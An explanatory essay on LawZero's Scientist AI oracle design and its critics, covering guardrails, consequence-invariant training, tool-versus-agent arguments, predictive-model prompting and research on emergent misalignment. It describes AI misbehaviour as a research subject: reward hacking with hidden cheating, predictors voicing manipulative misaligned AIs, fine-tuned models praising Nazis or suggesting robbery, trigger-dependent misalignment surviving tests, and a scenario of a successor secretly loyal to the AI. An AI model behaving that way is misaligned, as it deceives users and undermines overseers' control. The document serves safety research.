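The Predictor doesn't decide what happens to its answers. That is the job of the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and releases or withholds what it returns. Part of the scaffold is a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely a certain harm H is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system returns nothing. It compares the two as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail blocks the answer if

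log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after withholding ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people set in advance, just as people choose H.

Suppose H is a run on the bank, with a probability of 5% if the regulator publishes the system's answer and 2% if the system stays silent. The difference in log-odds is −2.94 − (−3.89) = 0.95, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. Log-odds measure proportional increases, so a rise from 0.02% to 0.05% would have almost the same effect. This rule is useful for rare disasters, but it also blocks answers that raise a negligible risk by a tiny absolute amount. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis.

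The guardrail does favour some outcomes over others. The defenders accept this because anyone with access to the code can read and audit that preference, whereas a goal in the Predictor's weights would be hidden.

### Which training signals the design forbids

Consequence-invariant training is the main part of the safety argument. The rule concerns the loss, the procedure that updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects have happened, are merely predicted, or are just what somebody hopes for. It excludes:

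- reward for answers that lead to results the developers like, or that please users
- planning methods that train the Predictor for the success its answers are expected to have
- feeding the results of deployment back into the same training run
- keeping the version whose forecasts turned out best after release

The last of these is dangerous even though it looks like ordinary quality control, as an invented case shows. Developers release two versions of a predictor, each to the regulators of 100 similar banks. Version A gives every bank a 17% chance of failure, and 17 fail. Version B gives every bank a 90% chance, the announcements cause runs, and 90 fail. Both versions are perfectly calibrated. But if each forecast is penalised by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, version A's total penalty is about 66 bits and version B's is only about 47, because the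 outcomes that B brought about are easier to predict. Developers who choose by accuracy after release would therefore keep version B, even if no one intended to ruin banks.

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between Predictors using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. Events after release may enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records, but they must not influence which future Predictors the developers select. A company that sells the system would find this rule hard to follow, since companies improve most products by keeping the versions that work out well for customers.

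The rule also has a mathematical form. Possible futures can be reshuffled in ways that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats two Predictors alike whenever they differ only by such a reshuffling. A reward for heads would violate this, because it would favour one Predictor over an otherwise identical one with heads and tails exchanged.

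In their example, a number z moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the system announces the probability of a move up. Any figure between 25% and 75% becomes true once announced, so requiring only accuracy would leave the system free to steer z. To steer it towards 10, the system would announce 75% both when z is 3 and when z is −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this. Exchanging up and down turns 3 into −3, so if it announces 75% at 3, it must announce 25% at −3, which makes z more likely to move away from 10 than towards it.

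The protection has gaps. The rule permits a system that always pushes z back towards 0, because that system is its own mirror image. Real situations also have fewer exact symmetries than coin tosses do, and the rule doesn't apply where the past already settles what will happen. Strictly, it applies only to the training process, since a half-trained Predictor makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could hardly test whether the rule holds, and that they haven't worked out exactly how its mathematical and plain-language versions relate.

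### Why it may still predict the effects of its answers

The rule doesn't prevent the Predictor from learning what effects its answers have. For the guardrail to work, the Predictor must be able to estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the system announces 17%, 5% or nothing.

These questions treat the announcement as set from outside. Normally an announcement is also evidence, so anyone who hears that a reliable oracle has announced 60% will conclude that the bank's accounts look bad. If a technician forces the display to show 60%, the figure is not evidence about the accounts, but depositors who see it may still rush to withdraw their money. The Predictor has to treat an imagined announcement like the forced display, using it to change its estimates of the future but not of the past.

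The developers also have to stop training from correcting an estimate by changing the announcement. Suppose the Predictor estimates that announcing 17% would give the bank a 30% chance of failing, and the posterior puts that chance at 35%. Training can raise the 30% estimate, but it must not change the announced 17% to make the 30% correct, because that would teach the Predictor to choose announcements for their effects. When several possible announcements would each prove correct once made, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria.

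Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to "what if I announced this?" questions remains an open problem. The real data would contain few cases where somebody chose an announcement arbitrarily and observed what followed. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases and adding the results to the dataset.

### What the argument takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues call only what they prove a "theorem" and label much of the rest "assumption" or "claim", which makes it fairly easy to see where the case could be challenged. Their theorem limiting the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor itself depends on premises about how rare such Predictors are.

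The paper assumes that contextualization can be done. It states what the rewritten data must look like but gives no algorithm for producing them. Labelling the author of a signed article is easy, but it is much less clear how to treat a table of measurements, which usually reaches the dataset because somebody reported it. Treating such tables as claims leaves the system very few facts to learn from, while treating them as facts means accepting fraudulent ones too. The paper predicts occasional errors and says the system should respond with more uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself.

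Their second large assumption is that factual explanations will dominate the posterior. They again argue from compression. Suppose 50 laboratories report that a compound kills a bacterium. Encoding each report separately at 5 bits takes 250 bits. If the predictor instead uses 5 bits to encode "the compound kills the bacterium", and each report then takes half a bit, the total is 30 bits. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so the shortest explanation of why many people make a claim is often that it is true.

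But any common cause helps compress the data. If the 50 reports were all copied from one press release, "they copied the press release" saves just as many bits, and the compound may do nothing. A good Bayesian predictor would weigh both explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as a measurement that only one of them predicts. Where measurements are scarce, as with people's motives or the distant past, there may be little evidence to distinguish them.

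A related assumption is that the Predictor will learn that "x is true" means that x is true, and not something close to it, such as "careful people would say x". Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would eventually clash with measurements, translations and logical consequences, and that the extra rules needed to avoid these clashes would lengthen the description. That is plausible for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful. But when the only evidence is what careful people say, the two meanings predict nearly the same records. Bengio and colleagues treat both assumptions as things to test, for instance by asking about the same claim in its factual form and in its "someone said" form, and by checking that translations and paraphrases get the same answer.

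The paper also assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and that nobody has chosen the data to steer its answers. Even a perfect posterior might not make the whole system safe, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to serious harm. The paper lists this as a separate condition for the builders of any real system to check.

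### What LawZero has built by late 2026

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The safety paper, published in July, proposed experiments. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

Published evidence from the system itself is lacking. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Scientist AI, though the page is incomplete, since it omits the July paper. The one experimental paper on the page reported that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers mask parts of their internal activity or add noise to it. That result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but it doesn't test contextualization,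 the Explainer or consequence-invariant training.

LawZero's plan has changed. When it launched in 2025, it intended to start from open-source models, demonstrate the method and then seek the resources to match the largest systems, as TRT World reported in *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The July 2026 design rules out starting the real Predictor from a pretrained language model, though it still treats experiments with one as a possible source of evidence about the approach. In November, Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner than he had expected (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026). It now wants to show early that another way of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get its reward and hides the cheating.

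LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a promotional book excerpt in Be Giant. The first use would be a guardrail that estimates the risk that another company's AI agent is about to cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

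## The case that an oracle in use needs values anyway

Even if LawZero succeeds in building a Predictor with no goals, people will still act on its answers or connect it to software that acts for them. Some researchers therefore think the oracle proposal only moves the alignment problem elsewhere. If the Predictor doesn't determine which outcomes are worth having, the code around it or the person reading its answers must.

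### Tools that show a plan instead of carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that powerful AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes better than he can, but it does not work by maximizing any single quantity.

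Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's fuller definition. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and the alternatives. A driver using a navigation program, for example, can ask for another route. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, and he expected general AI to take this form by default.

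Critics replied that his description skips the hard parts. The tool has to work out what the user wants and what each action would cause. It has to search through far more plans than it could check one by one. Then it has to explain the result, which is difficult when the user can't understand the plan. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a disease, perhaps no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted.

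The designers might therefore tell the tool to pick whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs. The tool would then be choosing words for their effect on a reader, which makes it an agent in a small way. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will certainly die soon, and he ends his life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

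That story only works if the tool scores its answers by what happens after the patient reads them. Karnofsky's defenders pointed out that a sensible design would search for the plan in one step and write the explanation in another, without scoring the wording by its results. The Scientist AI separates the two steps in a similar way. This removes one way for a tool to go wrong, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a good plan.

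### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

The 2025 paper on Scientist AI describes a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning, but doesn't describe an ordinary classifier that way. Critics responded with an example that combines the two. Suppose a developer trains a network to classify chess moves by quality, and in one position it gives three moves a 62%, 55% and 31% chance of leading to a win. These are classifications when shown on a screen, but if the developer adds one line of code that plays the highest-rated move, the same unchanged network wins games. The critics conclude that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on how people use its outputs.

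Defenders reply that an oracle's answers are chosen for their truth, whatever the reader does next, while an agent changes its outputs to secure an outcome. Suppose the chess network's user announces that he will always play the lowest-rated move. An honest classifier gives the same three ratings as before, so he plays the 31% move and probably loses. A system whose goal was for him to win would reverse its ratings so that the best move came last. Powerful agents are dangerous because they can adapt in this way to reach their goals even when people try to stop them.

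The reply is right about the classifier. But the classifier and the added line together are still an agent, because the line selects each move for its chance of winning. The goal is visible, like the guardrail's preferences, and whoever controls the code can delete the line or change it to select losing moves.

Defenders add that the risk of creating an agent by accident depends on the training. It is highest for a system that learns from a company's share price over years of constant action, and much lower for one that learns only from whether its outputs match fixed data. Critics accept this, but suspect that the safer method needs more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power could reintroduce some agency. As an extreme case, they imagine a developer who draws a network's weights at random until one network predicts well. No outcome in the world guides that search,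 yet few people would call the result safer than that of ordinary training. Nobody in the exchange knew how to calculate the net effect on risk.

### Asking for a plan

"How can this cancer be cured?" is a harder test, because it has no single true answer. The Predictor only takes statements that are true or false, so somebody first has to turn the question into statements such as "plan A will cure this patient". With invented figures, the result might be:

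| Plan | Chance of a cure | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| A: surgery | 60% | Six weeks in hospital |
| B: high-dose chemotherapy | 70% | Lasting nerve damage in half of patients |
| C: a scarce drug at ten times the usual dose | 85% | Uses up the supply that 40 other patients need |

The evidence determines every figure in the table, but not which plan is best. A program that ranks the plans by their chance of a cure picks C. To prevent that, the programmer has to list the other effects that matter and decide how much each one counts. This difficulty doesn't show up in chess because the rules already define winning.

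A doctor could compare three plans and choose one herself, but she couldn't do that with a million. Searching that many plans for high scores also finds plans that score well only by mistake, even if the Predictor isn't deceptive. Suppose the Predictor badly overrates one plan in 10,000. Among a million plans, 100 will look excellent but won't be. If only ten are truly excellent, more than nine in ten of the plans at the top of the ranking will be mistakes.

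The search may also find a plan to stop using the system as an oracle. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan makes the best use of the available resources, which include a very capable AI. The most promising way to cure the cancer could be to let the system run the laboratory itself. A truthful tool would rank that plan first, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow it.

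### The values inside a guardrail

The Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to catch dangerous plans, but its builders must first make value judgments about which events count as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that humans should make, and they leave it unresolved. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

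They argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. That is reasonable when the answers being checked weren't selected for getting past the guardrail. But a planner that searches through a million plans applies optimization pressure. If the definition covers deaths but not nerve damage, plans that cause nerve damage will pass, and some of them will rank highly.

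The builders must also set a threshold. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio called it "a normative choice" about how much risk society will accept for each kind of harm. The right level depends on what a refusal costs. Suppose a hospital asks for a drug dose, and its staff judge a fatal overdose to be 50 times as bad as leaving the patient untreated for a day. Answering is then worthwhile if

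probability of overdose × 50 < 1

or in other words, if the probability is below 2%. If a refusal cost nothing, the threshold would be zero and the guardrail would block every answer that carried any risk. The actual design compares log-odds, but whoever sets its threshold still has to weigh harm against silence.

Some safety proposals require a mathematical formula that returns 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Bengio thinks such a formula is essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society, and his approach does avoid the need for one. His guardrail takes a description of harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor accounts for several interpretations of it. If the interpretations give different answers, he expects the probability of harm to move away from 0 or 1 and the guardrail to refuse more often.

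This doesn't always work, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of causing harm in a narrow sense of the word and a 20% chance in a broad sense. If the Predictor gives the narrow sense a weight of 70%, the overall figure is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 6.7%

and a guardrail with a limit of 5% blocks the plan. If the narrow sense has a weight of 90%, the figure is 2.9% and the plan goes through. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests keeping the whole range of probabilities and judging the plan by the highest one, here 20%. The guardrail can then release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. This is more cautious, but somebody still has to choose that much caution and accept the extra refusals.

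### Knowing what people call harm, and caring about it

A guardrail needs a Predictor that can model human values in detail. It has to predict that most people would consider losing a hand harmful and a haircut harmless, and that they disagree about many cases in between. These are facts about people, and a predictor can learn them the same way it learns facts about banks.

An oracle that cared about harm would change its answers to prevent it. One with human values, for example, would tell the regulator 2% to prevent a panic, even if the evidence supported a higher figure. The guardrail needs figures that depend only on the evidence, so a Predictor that adjusts them for a good cause can no longer serve as a neutral check.

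This greatly weakens the claim that a safe oracle must share human values. Its builders can use the word "harm" in a question and have the Predictor infer what people mean by it, which looks much easier than training a network to pursue the right goals. But people mean different things by "harm", so the builders have to decide whose view counts.

The Predictor can't settle that for them. Its training data records "torture is wrong" as something a certain person said, and that record is true whatever one believes about morality. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and that the system isn't guaranteed to reach moral truth even if there is one. It can estimate how many doctors or how many patients would approve of plan B, but whoever writes the scaffold has to choose which group's approval to estimate.

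### Why people may prefer agents

People may not be content with an oracle, even if it is safer. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason based on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits how much the whole process can speed up. If human approval takes half the time of each trade at a financial firm, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the human doesn't have that limit.

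Human oversight can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they picked among its suggestions. According to the essay, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same commercial point about present-day companies, which are building agents because their users want them. The argument is strongest where speed matters and errors do little harm. A banking regulator can wait an hour for an answer, and according to the essay itself, laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents. The argument shows only that oracles may lose customers, not that they would be unsafe.

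The essay's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument doesn't show how much better the agent would be. The essay also counts many choices inside a computation as actions, such as which parts of an input to focus on and which examples to learn from. A predictor can make these choices to fit a fixed dataset better without preferring any outcome in the world, so oracles could have much of the supposed advantage too.

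Other writers think most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction on fixed data, with only a thin layer of agency on top. But companies now put great effort into training their models to act, which suggests that prediction alone doesn't give them the product they want.

### Learning causes without acting

An oracle's clearest limitation is that it can't run experiments. Critics of Scientist AI argue that passive data can't establish what causes what. Suppose hospital records show that 80% of patients who take a supplement survive, compared with 50% of those who don't. In one model, the supplement saves lives. In another, it does nothing, but only the fitter half of patients take it, and 80% of them would survive anyway.

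Both models reproduce the records exactly, but they predict different results if doctors assign the supplement by tossing a coin. In the first model, 80% of the patients who get the supplement survive, compared with 50% of the others. In the second, half the patients in each group are fit, and 65% of each group survive. Collecting more records of the same kind would never distinguish the two models.

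But an oracle's data can also include thousands of trials that people have already run, and Bengio says that it can learn from the recorded actions of any agent, not only its own. It can also use general assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe everyday causes. Combining the results of old experiments can lead to new conclusions, so critics seem too harsh when they say that such a system only organizes what people already know. Their worry is fair, though, for questions that no past experiment bears on.

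For those questions, Bengio treats making the best prediction from the available data and deciding which new data to collect as separate tasks. A good predictor helps with the second because it can estimate an experiment's information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the gain is less than 0.01 bits, so the experiment is hardly worth running.

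People can then run the experiment and add the result to the data for a later training run. This is slower than letting the system experiment by itself, and choosing the experiments still requires values. The most informative test of a poison is to give it to people, so ranking experiments by information gain alone could recommend poisoning them. Bengio's answer is to make gaining information the user's goal, add a second goal of not hurting anyone, and have the guardrail check each proposed experiment.

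### Building an agent on the predictor

A system that chooses experiments is already partly an agent, and Bengio now intends to make Scientist AI a full one. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that people want agents. Bengio said his earlier presentations had put too much emphasis on the system not being an agent.

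His method starts with a question like the one used for the chess player. For each possible action, the system queries the Predictor for how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It uses the answers to build a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The goals are stated in the question, so people can read them.

Bengio recognizes that a search could find the Predictor's mistakes. A separately trained policy could learn which actions the guardrail wrongly approves, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He therefore wants the same network to answer which action to take and how likely that action is to cause harm. Developers would train it so that the policy doesn't exploit cases where the harm estimate is uncertain. The system would also estimate how far to trust each answer and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

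He said that a mathematical argument similar to his one for the Predictor gives the agent the same kind of guarantee. The safety paper he and his colleagues published three months later doesn't establish this. They exclude agents built on the Predictor from the paper's scope, and note that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. The guarantees also don't cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

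Bengio also thinks the system could be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps whose probabilities are consistent with each other. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Neither point settles the matter. A full-scale agent would need about as much computing power as the largest existing models, which LawZero can't afford on its own.

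Early tests with other systems have had mixed results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that giving predicted consequences a larger role in an agent's decisions didn't steadily make it safer and sometimes left more of its tasks unfinished. They used existing language models as the predictors, so the result is evidence about steering agents by forecasts in general, not about the Scientist AI itself.

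## When a predictor behaves like the agents it models

Unlike a forecast of a bank failure, a forecast of what someone will say can be identical to the thing it forecasts. If a predictor works out which lie a treasurer would tell an auditor and prints it, anyone could send that lie to the auditor. Critics of oracles therefore ask whether a system that predicts what agents say ends up acting as one of them.

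### How a forecast of words becomes an action

A language model starts out as a next-word predictor. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting the network so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word actually comes next. That word depends heavily on who is writing, so a good predictor has to infer the kind of author from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = sum over authors A of P(A | text) × P(next word | A, text)

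Suppose a text begins "The bank's property loans are", and the bank's press office and an independent inspector are equally likely to have written it. If the press office would continue with "sound" 90% of the time and the inspector 30% of the time (invented figures), the predictor gives "sound" a probability of 60%. Adding a greeting to shareholders before those words makes the press office 90% likely to be the author and raises the probability of "sound" to 84%, even though the greeting gives no information about the loans.

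To generate text, software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the predictor again. Each new word counts as evidence about the author. After the software picks "sound", the probability that the press office is the author rises from 50% to 75%, so the next sentence will probably praise the bank too. The output therefore tends to settle into the voice of one kind of author.

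A press officer chooses words to reassure shareholders. The predictor produces the same words only because a press officer would probably write them, but they reassure shareholders just as well. If somebody connects the predictor to an email account and adds each reply to its input, it will also answer objections as a press officer would. The combined system then works towards the press officer's aims, although training never rewarded the predictor for reassuring anyone.

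### Simulators and their characters

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Simulators* (Conjecture, 2022), an essay by a writer known as janus. It calls a language model such as GPT a simulator, and the things the model can portray, with or without goals, simulacra. GPT doesn't seem to pursue any one goal across everything it writes, but a suitable prompt (the text a user gives it to continue) can make it behave as though it had one.

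Earlier writers debated whether the safest AI to build was an agent, a "genie" that follows orders, or an oracle. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that, in janus's view, a language model is none of these but can portray any of them. Someone who prompts a language model to answer as an all-knowing expert gets an oracle of a sort, but this oracle is a character, and its answers are only as honest as that character would be.

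### Asking for text from a world with powerful AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out what this means for safety by comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world end up as text in a training set. The predictor treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded and infers what the world must be like for those words to exist. In the paper's example, learning that somebody will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure is already there today.

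This inference becomes dangerous when users ask for something that people are unlikely to produce. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in research. If the prompt is the title page of a paper that solves a problem no human has been able to solve, the predictor may infer that an AI wrote the paper and continue the text as that AI would. A misaligned AI, one with goals that people don't want it to have, might write such a paper to manipulate its readers.

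The invented figures below show how this could happen. The paper is dated next year, and "superhuman" means better at research than any person.

| Situation next year | Probability of the situation | Chance that such a paper then appears | Both together | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI exists, so humans write it | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% | 14% |
| A trustworthy superhuman AI writes it | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 29% |
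| A misaligned superhuman AI writes it | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 57% |

The predictor started with only a 2% probability that a misaligned superhuman AI would exist. But if a user has it write the paper many times, 57% of the versions will be its best guess at what such an AI would write. If the user asked instead for a routine progress report, which somebody would publish in all three situations, the share would stay at 2%. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, and the danger comes from asking for something so improbable.

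A predictor could imitate a misaligned superhuman AI even if its training data included no text by one, since it only has to recognize that one could exist. A predictor less capable than such an AI might imitate it poorly, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would also be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. That seems right, although reviewers are more likely to catch a human-level fraud than a superhuman one.

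Trying to fix this by adding news reports to the prompt that make powerful AI less likely, such as a report that a disaster destroyed the world's chip factories, can make things worse. Suppose the predictor gives the disaster a probability of 1%, and human researchers would still have a 0.1% chance of solving the problem after it. The probability of both is 0.001%. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.01% to the possibility that a misaligned superhuman AI already exists and has faked both the news and the paper, that explanation is ten times as likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prompts stop being safe once they are less probable than the existence of such an AI today.

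Hubinger and colleagues consider several other remedies, each with a weakness. Developers could mark every document with its date and web address, but somebody could fake these too. They could remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the predictor learns never to predict any, but some would probably slip through, and a powerful AI could get people to write what it wanted. Users could split a big request into many modest ones, but if each had an independent 1% chance of an answer in the voice of a misaligned AI, they should expect about one such answer per hundred requests. The most cautious option is to ask only for work that humans could plausibly produce. The researchers still consider careful prompting of predictors the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models.

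### Bad code, bad advice and the characters behind them

Hubinger and colleagues reasoned mostly about an idealized predictor. Some of the best evidence that real models also draw conclusions about who is speaking comes from a surprising 2025 result. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

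One possible explanation, based on the simulator account, is that the training makes malicious characters more probable in general, because somebody who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tested how general the effect is. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. On 44 test prompts, copies trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields were broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers were not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

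A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned too, so the training does more than undo earlier safety training. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned, although it received no examples of bad answers, only higher scores when its own answers were wrong. Its written reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and strengthened each one in the original model. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed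 misalignment in the retrained copies. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model*.

Several later papers support the idea that these characters are in the model before the harmful training begins. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised the rate of misaligned answers in four openly available models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful training and compares it with randomly chosen parts, which gives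 better evidence of a cause than features found only after a model is misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

The harmful training might instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing between the two explanations by adding a training target that preserves the differences between characters and checking whether the assistant still becomes harmful.

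Wang and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with about 200 examples of good behaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it can survive much more training than that. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. In another experiment, they mixed the two kinds of data, with insecure code making up a fifth of the examples. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string.

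A third experiment used recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. After training on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model would behave this way if it treated everything in the prompt as evidence about which character is speaking. The result also means that an oracle trained on text could pass thousands of ordinary checks and still answer badly when a question resembles a corrupt part of its training data.

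### Training text about AI

A model can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions alone. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of "the assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking. If models learn from descriptions in this way, a model told that it is an AI may behave like the AIs people have written about, many of which are villains.

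Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the assistant has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. Two of the models also trained on millions of artificial documents about AI, which made up about 1% of their training text and covered some of the scenarios but not others. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

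| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training with documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover and largely survived further training for chat. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with these documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

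The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, and only in scenarios the documents covered. After further training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They also found that documents about well-behaved AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

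Tice and colleagues say that their scenarios measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A good predictor should change that forecast when it learns from different documents about AI, as it would for any other subject. The forecast leads to misconduct only if someone uses it to determine what a real AI does. Chatbots work this way, but an oracle's builders don't have to use the forecast like that.

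Training text can also change what an action implies about a character. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking in realistic training can cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment disappeared when they also trained the model on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character.

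### The Assistant as one more character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine these findings into their persona selection model. On this account, a language model first learns to portray many characters, and further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which users meet as a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude. To predict how a training example will change the model, one should ask what sort of character would give the answer in that example.

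In one test, experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about not revealing a secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI obsessed with making them is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

The researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network just runs its characters, much as an operating system runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. Other possibilities lie in between. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a well-informed character who lies about the Games. Or it could switch, whenever the Games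 come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Both models would deceive users, but an examiner looking for a lying character wouldn't find one in the second.

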